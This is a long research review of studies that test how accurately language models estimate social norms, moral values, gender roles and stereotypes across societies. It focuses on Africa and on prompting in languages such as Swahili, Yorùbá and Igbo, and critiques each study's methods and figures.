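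Respondents who were asked why someone might object to kissing or flirting often chose "vulgar" rather than "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense". The more often respondents chose "vulgar" for a behaviour, the better the models identified the societies that were stricter about it, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies differed. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about differences over behaviour considered vulgar. Travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, but hardly anyone writes about where it is rude to read a newspaper. The explanation is plausible but provisional, since the survey covered only 15 behaviours. It fits the finding that models forecast religiosity better than trust in institutions.

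The models were also poor at estimating change. For 26 of the societies, the researchers also had ratings from 2000–2003, and they asked the models to estimate norms now and twenty years earlier. Guessing that every norm had become looser would have given the right direction in 56% of the scenarios. Gemini was right in 65%, but GPT-5 (52%), Claude (50%) and GPT-5.4 (46%) did worse than that guess.

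### Larger errors in Africa

Eriksson and colleagues report errors by region rather than for each African country. Before comparing regions, they removed each model's overall bias toward strict or lenient ratings in each society, so rating everything in Nigeria 0.3 points too strictly would not count as an error. The table gives the average remaining error, with the number of societies in brackets. "West" includes all of Europe.

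| Model | West (38) | Latin America (14) | Asia (22) | Africa (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

After adjustment for level, every model's errors were largest for Africa, 23% to 44% above its errors for the West. Without the adjustment, GPT-5.4's errors were about the same for both regions (0.93 and 0.94), while the other three models still did worse for Africa. Errors varied more between individual societies than between regions, with GPT-5's adjusted errors ranging from 0.60 to 1.34.

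Errors also tended to be smaller for societies with higher human development. Across the 85 societies with a score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, the correlation between score and error ranged from −.52 to −.77, depending on the model. This pattern is usually attributed to the training text, but the survey data suggest that something else is at least partly responsible.

Two features of a society's ratings predicted the models' errors better than development did: how unusual its pattern of norms is compared with the average of the other societies, and how widely its average ratings spread from the worst behaviour to the best. In a regression that included development and both features, most of the link between development and error disappeared, and for GPT-5.4 and Claude the remainder was indistinguishable from zero. The spread of the ratings mattered most. The models overstate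 the contrast between good and bad manners nearly everywhere, so they should make larger errors in societies where average ratings bunch near the middle of the scale.

Average ratings can bunch together because people disagree with one another, avoid the ends of the scale, or answer carelessly. Careless answers have this effect because random responses pull every average toward the middle. The share of participants who passed the survey's attention check varied greatly between societies, so some of what looks like model error in poorer countries could be survey error. This can't be settled statistically, because more developed societies also tend to have more widely spread ratings (a correlation of .71), which makes the influences of development and spread hard to separate.

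Another measure suggests that the models capture what is distinctive about African societies at least as well as what is distinctive about Western ones. GPT-5 reproduced 25% of a society's departure from the world average in both regions. Claude reproduced 24% in Africa and 18% in the West, and Gemini 33% and 29%. All of these figures are low, so the larger errors for African countries such as Chad seem to come less from a particular gap in the models' knowledge of Africa than from a general weakness that has more effect there.

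### Prompts in the survey's own languages

The main prompts were in English, but respondents had answered in their own languages, so Eriksson and colleagues repeated the task in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The two African societies were Algeria, prompted in Arabic, and Rwanda, prompted in Kinyarwanda. The others were Brazil, China, France, Germany, Greece, Iran, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Poland, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Turkey and Vietnam.

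| Model | Relative spread, English | Relative spread, local | Correlation, English | Correlation, local | Error, English | Error, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 58% | .24 | .33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 72% | .15 | .27 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 82% | .24 | .29 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 58% | .30 | .43 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Every figure improved, but the errors fell by only 0.02 to 0.11 points, and for three of the four models the reduction could be due to chance. These are averages over all 16 societies, so they don't show whether Kinyarwanda improved the estimates for Rwanda.

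The large gains in spread don't necessarily mean that the models estimated differences between countries more accurately. If a model simply gives higher numbers in German than in Turkish, asking about Germany in German and Turkey in Turkish will make the two countries seem to differ, even if the model has no information about either. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When Claude answered about each country in that country's own language, the relative spread nearly doubled, from 41% to 80%, but the estimates tracked the real differences no better than in English. GPT-5's estimates didn't improve either, and the slight improvements for GPT-5.4 and Gemini were no larger than the statistical uncertainty.

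Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner comparison, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation can't account for differences between them. The researchers calculated how much of the surveyed difference between the two countries the models reproduced across scenarios, expressed as a slope where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. The slopes ran from −.02 to .10 in English and from −.19 to .06 in Arabic, so no model recovered the difference in either language. The test used at most 30 scenarios, and sampling error in the survey pushes the slopes toward zero, but even a generous correction for that error would leave them far below 1. The result agrees with Zahraei and Asgari's finding that models often give identical answers for Arabic-speaking countries.

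### The profile without a named society

The researchers also had the models rate all 150 scenarios without naming a society, then compared each model's default ratings with its ratings for each of the 90 societies. The default ratings from GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were closest to their ratings for the United States. Claude's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States just behind. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest.

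This agrees with the WVS studies that found default answers closest to Western publics, but the default ratings are closer to each model's portrayal of American norms than to the norms Americans report. When Eriksson and colleagues compared the default ratings with the survey, American norms ranked only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies, depending on the model.

This is probably because two sets of ratings from the same model share its biases. If the model rates everything too strictly and exaggerates the contrast between good and bad manners, it will do so both by default and when asked about Americans. Those errors cancel when we compare the two sets, but not when we compare either set with real Americans' ratings. A model that is too strict may well be closer to the real norms of a somewhat stricter country.

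It's unclear why the defaults resemble the American estimates rather than, for example, the Brazilian ones. The estimated profile for the United States ranked only between 40th and 81st most typical of the 90 societies, so typicality doesn't explain the resemblance. Perhaps a question in English that names no country already suggests an American setting, so adding "United States" changes little, but the study didn't test this.

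Naming a different country doesn't change a model's estimates much either. Its estimates for a single society were on average only 0.19 to 0.23 points from its average for all 90, while its errors in Africa were around 0.8 points or more. A Zambian who mentions Zambia will therefore get only a slightly different answer about manners.

### Mostly students

The survey was not representative of any country. Researchers recruited people through email, social media and survey organisations, and nearly all participants answered online. In the average society, 70% were students and the mean age was 28. The prompts referred to "people" from each society, so a model could have described Rwandans correctly and still failed to match Rwandan students' answers.

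To test this, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its answers with those of students in 54 societies. The correlation rose only from .28 to .30. They also found that the averages for students alone were almost identical to those for everyone surveyed, with a correlation of .98. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because students were included in the full sample and were usually its largest group.

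A separate check compared participants' values with those in the WVS and its European counterpart, which interview representative samples. Across societies, the two sets of results correlated at .85 for strength of belief in God, .74 for gender equality, and .73 for acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce. The study's samples therefore capture broad differences between countries, so they are unlikely to be the main reason for correlations as low as .23. But the check covered values rather than manners, and representative figures on belief in God existed for only 74 of the 90 societies.

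The samples are a bigger problem for Africa than for Europe, because a smaller share of African adults have been to university or can easily fill in an online questionnaire. The survey interviewed some participants in person in Benin and Mauritius, but elsewhere it was unlikely to reach people such as elderly farmers. If they judge flirting or cursing more strictly than students do, the survey understates how strict their societies are.

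## Prompting in Swahili, Yorùbá and Igbo

Most of the tests so far used English for sub-Saharan Africa, but many Nigerians could ask a chat model the same question in Yorùbá, Igbo or Hausa. Changing the language might lead the model to draw more on text by people who hold local views, since Yorùbá speakers wrote much of the Yorùbá text it learned from. The model might also interpret the question less accurately and make more mistakes. Or nothing relevant might change, because the model has learned one set of attitudes and expresses it in every language.

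To tell these apart, researchers need to ask the same questions in both languages, name the country in both prompts or in neither, and compare the answers with a survey. If the model draws on local text, its answers should move toward the local public's on each question. If it understands the African language less well, it should also do worse in that language on questions with known answers. If nothing relevant changes, the answers should stay about the same.

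A model's average distance from the public is not enough to settle the question, as an invented example shows. The first row gives the shares of Kenyans who told Pew that homosexuality and divorce are morally unacceptable. The other rows show how often three imaginary models might give that answer.

| | Homosexuality | Divorce | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan public (Pew) | 80% | 30% | |
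| Model asked in English | 30% | 10% | 35 points |
| Model asked in Swahili that draws on local text | 70% | 25% | 7.5 points |
| Model asked in Swahili that guesses | 50% | 50% | 25 points |

The guessing model's answers are closer to Kenyans' on average than those of the model prompted in English, even though they don't reflect any understanding of the questions. Its answers on divorce show that it is guessing, because they overshoot the public's. A model could also draw on Swahili text for some questions and misread others, and the two effects could cancel out, leaving its average error almost unchanged.

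### Online text and errors in 21 languages

*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to link models' errors to language. The researchers put 94 WVS questions to GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o for 21 country-language pairs, including Swahili in Kenya, Hausa in Nigeria, Amharic in Ethiopia and Shona in Zimbabwe. They wrote each prompt in the local language and told the model to answer as a citizen of the country. They then averaged three runs and compared the result with the average answer of people interviewed in that language.

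The paper uses each language's share of the world's websites as a rough measure of how much text in that language the models had learned from. English has 49.7%, German 5.4%, Swahili 0.0015%, Amharic 0.0006%, and Hausa and Shona 0.0001% each. By the paper's count, Hausa has four times as many native speakers as Greek, but Greek has 5,000 times as many websites.

The models made more errors in languages with less text online. The logarithm of a language's share of websites accounted for 72% of the variation in error rates between languages for GPT-4-turbo and 44% for GPT-4o. The gap between languages with a lot of text online and those with little was about ten percentage points smaller for the newer model, GPT-4o, partly because it did worse than GPT-4-turbo in some of the languages with plenty of text, including English.

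These results depend on an unusual definition of an error:

error if |model's answer − survey average| / survey average ≥ 50%

In the paper's example, the survey average is 8 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the model answers 4. The difference is 4, which is 50% of 8, so the answer counts as an error. Dividing by the survey average makes the test much stricter at the low end of the scale than at the high end:

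| Survey average | Model's answer | Difference | Difference / survey average | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% | Yes |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 37.5% | No |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 50% | Yes |

The second and third rows describe the same opinions. Reversing the questionnaire's scale would change 8 to 3 and 5 to 6, and an acceptable answer would then count as an error.

This matters for African countries because WVS respondents rate how justifiable actions such as abortion or divorce are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A public that condemns something has a low average, so a one-point miss can count as an error, while a three-point miss for a permissive public may not. Ethical values, security and political culture were the three subjects on which the languages with little text had clearly higher error rates. Part of the difference in ethics could therefore come from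 the formula. Kazemi and colleagues tried thresholds other than 50%, but every threshold has the same bias.

Income or cultural similarity to rich countries may also explain the link between text and errors. Languages with few websites are mostly spoken in poorer countries, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not control for either factor. They also never asked about Nigeria in English, so their results don't show whether Hausa prompts made the answers better or worse. GPT-4o might have misjudged Nigerian opinion just as badly in English.

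Swahili didn't fit the general pattern. Kazemi and colleagues suggest this is because English is so common in Kenya, which would mean English text about the country made up for the shortage of Swahili text. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Their native-speaking reviewers also found that translation could change a question's meaning. The Hausa questionnaire uses a word for terrorism where the English question is about crime, and the Swahili word "imani" doesn't fully convey "religion". A model that answers the Hausa and English questions differently may therefore have interpreted both correctly. The fair comparison for its Hausa answers is with the answers of people who heard the Hausa wording.

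### How well models understand African languages

When a model answers survey questions differently in an African language than in English, the reason could well be weak comprehension rather than culture. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) compared models in English and 14 African languages on seven tasks, including reading comprehension, school mathematics and translation. GPT-4o averaged 85.1 in English and 66.0 in the African languages. When it had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, it scored 89.2 in English and 66.3 in the African languages. Survey questions call for a similar skill, because a respondent has to work out what agreeing with a statement would imply. A model that overlooks a "not" will give the opposite of the answer it would have given in English.

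Scores again rose with the amount of text available in each language. One large collection of web text holds about 9 terabytes of English, 2.4 gigabytes of Swahili, 251 megabytes of Igbo, 239 megabytes of Yorùbá and 5 megabytes of Wolof. Among the African languages, GPT-4o and the other models did best in Swahili and worst in Wolof. More text could improve comprehension, knowledge of local opinion, or both, so a correlation between the amount of text and accurate survey answers can't show which matters.

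Newer models understand these languages better than the 2024 models in AfroBench, but the differences between languages may last longer. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists five Claude models' results on professionally translated exam questions. The models reached 78% to 91% of their English scores in Swahili but only 53% to 80% in Yorùbá. Results in Swahili are therefore not a reliable way to predict results in Yorùbá.

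### Norms in Yorùbá

*AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) tested how much switching to Yorùbá affects models' answers to questions about Yorùbá culture. Local experts wrote 65 scenarios about what people should or must not do, on subjects such as greetings, food, oaths and pregnancy. In one, a man named Ade is sitting in a chair when an elder enters without greeting him, and the model has to say what Ade should do.

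Each scenario has three possible answers. The right one follows the Yorùbá norm that the younger person must greet first. The second is a generic answer, which the researchers got by removing the cultural details and asking a model such as ChatGPT. The third follows an invented norm that sounds local, for example that Ade may not greet the elder until the elder acknowledges him.

The models received the scenarios and answers in English or Yorùbá. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer.

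| Model and language | Right | Generic | Invented norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 98.46 | 0.00 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5, Yorùbá | 89.23 | 1.54 | 9.23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 95.38 | 3.08 | 1.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Yorùbá | 89.23 | 3.08 | 7.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 85.94 | 9.23 | 4.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Yorùbá | 52.31 | 9.23 | 38.46 |

GPT-5 got 64 of the 65 scenarios right in English and 58 in Yorùbá. Five of its six additional errors were invented norms, as were all four of Gemini's, and Llama's generic answers didn't increase. When the language changed, the models became worse at telling a real Yorùbá norm from a false one, rather than falling back on general common sense.

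Llama got 34 answers right in Yorùbá (52%), whereas guessing among the three options would give about 22 (33%), so its score was further above chance than Gali and colleagues' "barely" suggests. Guessing would also have split the errors about equally between the two wrong options, but Llama chose the invented norm about four times as often as the generic answer. It may have identified the question as one about Yorùbá custom and picked an answer that sounded traditional. Gali and colleagues suggest that Yorùbá prompts may push models toward "cultural" answers that they lack the knowledge to get right, but leave this for later research.

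Weaker comprehension of Yorùbá fits these results best, but the test left little room for Yorùbá prompts to help. GPT-5 made only one mistake in English, so Yorùbá could have improved its score by one scenario at most. The instructions were in English in both versions and said that the scenario was Yoruba, so even the English version identified the culture. A loss of six scenarios out of 65 is also close to what chance could produce. People corrected the machine-translated Yorùbá, but some of it may still have been harder to follow than the English.

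The order of the answers is another weakness. The researchers put the right answer first when they wrote the items, and the paper doesn't say whether they shuffled the options before testing. If they didn't, a model that tends to choose the first option would have had an advantage.

Experts decided which answers in AfriNORM were right, so it doesn't measure public opinion. Nearly everyone in Ibadan may know that the young greet their elders first, even if some think the rule is outdated. A survey would show what share of people think so, but a model that knows the rule could still misjudge that share.

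### Recognising and explaining Igbo customs

The only clear improvement in a sub-Saharan language comes from *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026). Its 296 questions cover family, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. The researchers wrote them using Igbo community sources instead of websites, and native speakers checked every question. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces.

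Each question has a four-option multiple-choice version and an open version, in which the model explains the custom in two to four sentences. A native-speaking linguist graded the explanations for 59 questions. Each explanation received a knowledge score from 0 to 2 for how faithful it was to Igbo culture, and a separate score from 0 to 2 for the quality of its language.

The table's multiple-choice columns compare prompts wholly in English with prompts wholly in Igbo. The last two columns show how scores for the explanations changed when the question switched to Igbo but the instructions stayed in English. The table omits an eighth model, GPT-OSS 20B, which returned no answer to most of the multiple-choice questions.

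| Model | Multiple choice, English | Multiple choice, Igbo | Change in knowledge score | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 98.1% | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 91.1% | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 86.6% | +0.08 | −0.10 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 74.4% | +0.03 | −0.24 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 46.1% | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 51.5% | −0.10 | −1.36 |
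| LLaMA 3 8B Lite | 96.8% | 64.8% | −0.02 | −2.00 |

Six of the eight models showed no statistically clear change in knowledge. The smaller LLaMA models often produced broken or endlessly repeated Igbo, which lowered their language scores. Much of the drop in multiple-choice scores also came from the language of the instructions. LLaMA 3.3 70B answered 91.6% of the Igbo questions correctly with English instructions but 46.1% with Igbo instructions.

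Gemini's knowledge score rose from 0.24 in English to 0.58 with the question in Igbo and 0.78 with the whole prompt in Igbo. This is consistent with the Igbo wording giving the model access to things it had learned from Igbo text. The gain from putting the question in Igbo is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.58.

The gain could have less interesting explanations. One person graded all the answers and, although the models' names were hidden, could see which language each answer was in. That grader may have been slightly more generous to explanations in good Igbo. Some questions also lose information in English. A proverb is easier to recognise in its original words than in translation, so the gain could come from remembering the proverb, without any wider shift toward an Igbo point of view.

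Even Gemini's best score is well below half the maximum, and the other models showed little knowledge of the customs in either language. The grader marked only 4% of the English explanations correct, and no more than 7% in either condition with Igbo. On the same 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right multiple-choice option 87% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time.

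That contrast also casts doubt on high scores in other multiple-choice tests, including AfriNORM. A model can often pick the right option by ruling out those that look wrong, without being able to describe the custom. Grading with another model would have hidden the problem. When Uzor and colleagues had Gemini grade the seven other models' explanations, it gave an average knowledge score of 0.57, compared with the linguist's 0.05.

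Training on African text was not enough to help either. AfriqueQwen 14B, a model adapted for African languages, scored about the same for knowledge as larger general models, and its multiple-choice score fell 25 points when the prompt was in Igbo. The model is fairly small, so such training may still be useful, but here it didn't compensate for the model's other limits.

### When comprehension is not the obstacle

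If local-language prompts failed to bring out local views only because models understood the languages poorly, they should succeed in languages that models handle well. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, Portuguese and English. Danish and Dutch are useful because each is spoken mainly in one country, so a prompt in Danish strongly suggests that the user is Danish.

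The researchers asked each model to imagine what ten random people would say about a topic, without naming a country or asking for the model's own opinion. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with results from the WVS and its European counterpart. They tested three models from Google's Gemma family and three from OpenAI, up to GPT-4o.

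Five of the six models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion when prompted in Dutch, and three of the six matched it better than Danish opinion when prompted in Danish. None did so in Portuguese, where the researchers compared the answers with opinion in Portugal and Brazil. So prompts in well-supported languages sometimes still bring out American views.

Better language skills brought the Gemma models closer to local public opinion in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, skill helped only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched local opinion less well. Rystrøm and colleagues suspect that skill matters up to a certain level, after which other parts of training matter more. This is a guess, because the study had three models in each family, but it would explain why poor comprehension could be a large obstacle in Yorùbá and a minor one in Dutch.

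A model's consistency was a better predictor of how closely it matched public opinion than its language skills were. A consistent model takes similar positions when asked about the same topic repeatedly, and models tended to be less consistent outside English. A prompt in an African language could therefore produce a poor match through noise alone, even if the model had learned nothing false about the country.

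### Eight African languages in one study

To study moral judgments, Vicario and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini 13 questions about whether actions are justifiable, using the wording and languages of the WVS and its European counterpart. The languages included Swahili, Hausa, Yorùbá, Igbo, Amharic, Oromo, Shona and Ndebele. The model answered each question ten times in each language, and no prompt named a country.

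On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers in every language stayed within the range typical of WEIRD countries, although publics differ widely. The paper contradicts itself on whether the model was more or less accepting than publics elsewhere, so the narrow range is a safer finding than the direction of the difference. The model condemned tax cheating, bribery and similar offences almost everywhere, and more strictly than the publics did.

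The opposite happened with questions about political violence. Publics nearly everywhere reject it, but the model's answers varied a good deal with the language. Since the publics agree, differences in local opinion can't explain this variation, so changing the language can make a model's answers more diverse without bringing them closer to local views. The researchers think the model may have interpreted the phrase as something milder in some languages than in others, which would be a failure of comprehension or translation.

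The paper's text gives no separate result for any African language, so the study is less informative about them than the list suggests. Vicario and colleagues combined the answers into country scores, weighting each language by its share of the survey interviews. Kenya's score is therefore 86% English and 14% Swahili, while Nigeria's is 55% English, 28% Hausa, 14% Yorùbá and 3% Igbo. Ethiopia's score depends mostly on Amharic, and Zimbabwe's mostly on Shona.

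Because none of the prompts named a country, the researchers could have checked whether the English or the Shona answers they already had were closer to Zimbabwean opinion. This would have approximated the test needed for the three explanations, though with a small model that was already old by 2026.

### A test with Afrobarometer's own translations

Strong models seem somewhat less accurate when asked in Yorùbá, and asking in Igbo seems to have helped once, but neither result concerns opinions. The evidence on Swahili is even more limited. GeoPoll's synthetic Kenyan respondents were no more accurate in Swahili than in English, but the models behind them were weak. Eriksson and colleagues included Kinyarwanda in their test of 16 societies but reported only averages, and tests in Akan and Hausa have been about stereotypes. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* never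 used a sub-Saharan language for its language-only prompt.

Putting Afrobarometer's translated questions to a current model would be the most direct way to find out whether the language matters, but none of these studies did so. Kenya would be a good place to start. In the WVS, only 175 Kenyan interviews (14%) were held in Swahili, for a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Afrobarometer's Round 9 has about 1,620, for a margin of about two and a half points, before accounting for how the survey selects its respondents.

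The researchers would take the exact English and Swahili wording that the interviewers read out and give each question to the model in four ways:

| | No country named | Kenya named |
|---|---|---|
| English | The default answer | The effect of naming Kenya |
| Swahili | The effect of the language alone | The effect of both |

The prompts would need to ask for percentages as well as single answers, since the two often differ. The researchers would also include some questions on which Kenyans lean conservative and others on which they don't, so that no one would mistake a general shift toward conservative answers for knowledge of Kenyan opinion.

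Researchers could measure comprehension separately by describing a respondent's view in a sentence of Swahili and asking the model which answer that person would choose. If the respondent says that leaders should never stay in office after losing an election, one answer is correct. A model that often fails this check hasn't understood the question well enough for its own answers to mean much. If it passes and its own answers still don't move toward the Kenyan public's, comprehension is not the main problem.

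The researchers should compare the model's answers with those of Kenyans interviewed in Swahili, Kenyans interviewed in English, and all Kenyan respondents together, since the first two groups probably differ. A Swahili prompt might bring the answers closer to Swahili-speaking respondents but no closer to the country as a whole. Tanzania, where Swahili is also widely spoken, would be a further check. If Swahili prompts move the answers toward Tanzanian opinion as much as toward Kenyan opinion, even on questions where the two publics disagree, the model is responding to the language, not the country.

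## Gender roles and stereotypes in Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) tested models with survey questions, which they answer by stating a view, and with requests for stories or film scripts, in which they have to decide whether the doctor or the cook is a man or a woman. Those choices can follow a pattern that a model's survey answers don't show.

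### Asking about roles and writing about them

The researchers first surveyed 695 adults: 260 in Kenya, 200 in Nigeria, 205 in India and 30 in the United States. They asked who most often performs each of 22 roles in the respondent's country, with answers from "almost always men" to "almost always women". Twelve of the roles were occupations, such as doctor, cook and farmer, and ten were household activities, such as shopping for groceries.

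These questions are about what people do, not what they should do. A Kenyan who says that women usually look after elderly parents may think men ought to do more of it. A model that gives the same answer therefore reflects how Kenyans see their society, but not necessarily their values.

The researchers recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements and let them choose which language to answer in. In Kenya, 120 answered in Swahili. In Nigeria, 47 answered in Hausa and 41 in Yorùbá, and only 23% of the Hausa group were women. The American answers matched official job statistics closely (a correlation of .95), and the Indian answers less well (.42). The researchers had no comparable statistics for Kenya or Nigeria.

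They then tested eight models. Five were general: GPT-5.1, three Llama models and Mistral Small. The other three were adapted to particular countries, including UlizaLlama3 for Swahili and N-ATLaS for Hausa and Yorùbá. Each model answered the survey question and separately wrote material for videos, podcasts, films and images featuring characters such as "a Kenyan person" working as a doctor. The writing prompts never mentioned gender. GPT-4o-mini then identified the main character's gender.

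Both kinds of output received a score from −2 (male) to +2 (female), which converts to a percentage:

male share = 100 × (2 − average score) / 4

An answer of "most often men" scores −1, which counts as 75% male. A script with a male lead counts as 100% male, one with a female lead as 0%, and one with no identifiable lead as 50%.

| Country and language | Male share when asked | Male share in written media | Statistically clear difference? |
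|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% | No |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% | Yes |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% | No |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% | No |
| Nigeria, Yorùbá | 39.1% | 71.9% | Yes |

The five general models' answers to direct questions had an average correlation of .81 with the national surveys. Across all eight models, the correlation was about .23 lower for written media.

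The local-language questions were mostly in English, with only the name of the role in Swahili, Hausa or Yorùbá, whereas the writing prompts were entirely in the local language. The difference between the two columns could therefore come from the task as well as the language. Comparing only the written media avoids this problem, and the male share still rises from 51.3% in English to 62.4% in Swahili and 71.9% in Yorùbá.

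The English figure, though, is 51.3% for all four nationalities, including Americans and Indians. Four separate sets of scripts are unlikely to match to a tenth of a point, so the researchers may have pooled them. If they did, the figure isn't specific to English scripts about Kenyans or Nigerians.

The Hausa result is also hard to interpret. The only Hausa writing prompt printed in the paper is for a script about "some Nigerians" working as doctors. The plural makes scripts with no single main character more likely. These scripts count as 50% male, so they could hide a preference for men. Leaving them out didn't change the overall result, but that check combined all the languages.

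### Why the answers and the scripts differ

Kazemi and colleagues think that the models reproduce patterns in the media they were trained on. Studies of film and television find about three male characters for every female one. An analysis of 232 Nigerian films found that only 18% of female characters had paid work. A model may continue a prompt as similar texts do, drawing on descriptions of society when asked who usually cooks and on existing scripts when asked to write one.

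The best evidence for this explanation is UlizaLlama3, whose makers trained it further on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers. It was the only model whose lead characters were more often female than its direct answers implied, though the difference was borderline statistically significant. N-ATLaS, built on a similar Llama model but trained on different text, had lead characters who were clearly more often male than its direct answers implied.

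Models often repeat one answer in role play, but here they did not always pick the likelier gender. If they had, nearly every cook and primary teacher would have been a woman. The figures below cover all eight models and four countries, with the scores converted by the same formula.

| Role | Male share when asked | Male share in written media |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 21% | 74% |
| Playing with children | 17% | 63% |
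| Primary teacher | 7% | 38% |
| Farmer feeding own household | 47% | 83% |
| Engineer | 82% | 76% |
| Doctor | 70% | 58% |
| Legislator | 86% | 67% |

In the scripts, men held many roles that the models associated with women, but there were also more female doctors and legislators than the direct answers implied. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the male share of such roles was already too high to rise much, but that doesn't explain why the male share of doctors fell by 12 points. Instruction tuning may encourage models to show women in prestigious jobs, but the study didn't test this.

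*Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) found that language models tended to treat "a person" as male. They were likely to infer "He prepared a meal" from "A person prepared a meal", but not "She prepared a meal". This may be relevant to cooks, since a prompt about "a Kenyan person" also leaves the gender open.

Measurement error could explain some of the male shift. The Yorùbá translation confused "cook" with "police officer", though one role in 22 can change an average by at most 4.5 points. Pronouns are a wider problem, because Swahili and Yorùbá use the same one for "he" and "she". The people who checked GPT-4o-mini's gender labels read English translations of the scripts, so a translation that turned a neutral pronoun into "he" would have misled them. Pronouns can't explain the whole shift, because Hindi verbs show gender and the shift was largest in Hindi.

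Telling the models to change their casting didn't solve the problem. When prompted for balanced representation, GPT-5.1 overcorrected toward women, which lowered the correlation between its scripts and the national surveys from .45 to −.22. Telling the models to match the real demographics of the job in the named country didn't reliably help, even though they could describe those demographics fairly well when asked.

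A good score on questions is therefore weak evidence about what a model writes. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) used the same stereotype measure on test sentences and generated text in English, and Kazemi and colleagues report that it found no correlation between the two scores.

### SAFARI's stereotypes from four countries

*SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) collected the generalisations about groups that people hear around them. These differ from answers about who usually does a job, which describe society. Local organisations interviewed 410 people by phone, at least 100 each in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The participants came from 56 ethnic groups and spoke in their preferred language.

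Each participant took up to 15 minutes to name 10 to 15 stereotypes, with no more than three about any one group. They rated how offensive each one was and how commonly people used it. Except in Swahili, the interviewers wrote the answers in English, and linguists translated them back into the participant's language. Interviewers noticed that stereotypes often sounded less offensive in English, so translation may have weakened them.

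The dataset has 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 African languages. Over half concern ethnic groups. Another 1,034 concern gender, and 58% of those are about women.

To test models, Verma and colleagues used a method from Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023), in *SeeGULL*, an earlier stereotype dataset, give this pair as an example:

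- A seductive person bought a coat.
- An Italian person bought a coat.

The second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, so the right answer is "neutral". If the model infers that the buyer is Italian, the test counts this as endorsing the stereotype that Italians are seductive. "Endorsing" is a strong word for this mistake, because even someone who believed that all Italians are seductive would have no reason to think that every seductive person is Italian.

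The table gives the percentage of stereotypes that each model endorsed, first in English and then in the local language.

| Model | Kenya: English / Swahili | Ghana: English / Akan | Nigeria: English / Hausa | South Africa: English / Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1 / 16.8 | 4.5 / 7.8 | 8.1 / 9.3 | 2.5 / 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.0 / 17.0 | 9.3 / 19.5 | 7.8 / 16.8 | 4.5 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 23.6 / 19.8 | 9.2 / 9.6 | 8.8 / 17.0 | 5.7 / 5.2 |
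| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.2 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 34.4 | 18.7 / 30.7 | 16.0 / 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.8 / 20.6 | 12.9 / 27.2 | 11.0 / 16.0 | 7.2 / 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.5 / 26.9 | 14.1 / 29.5 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 12.1 / 17.8 |

Claude Opus 4.5's rate was roughly twice as high in Akan and Hausa as in English, while GPT-5.1's was lower in Swahili than in English. The rate was higher in the local language in 17 of the 24 comparisons, including all 12 in Akan and Hausa. But Verma and colleagues emphasise that the English rate was often higher, and suggest that models may handle the local languages too poorly to produce meaningful answers. That explanation fits the results poorly, because five of the seven cases with a higher English rate are in Swahili, which models understand better than most African languages.

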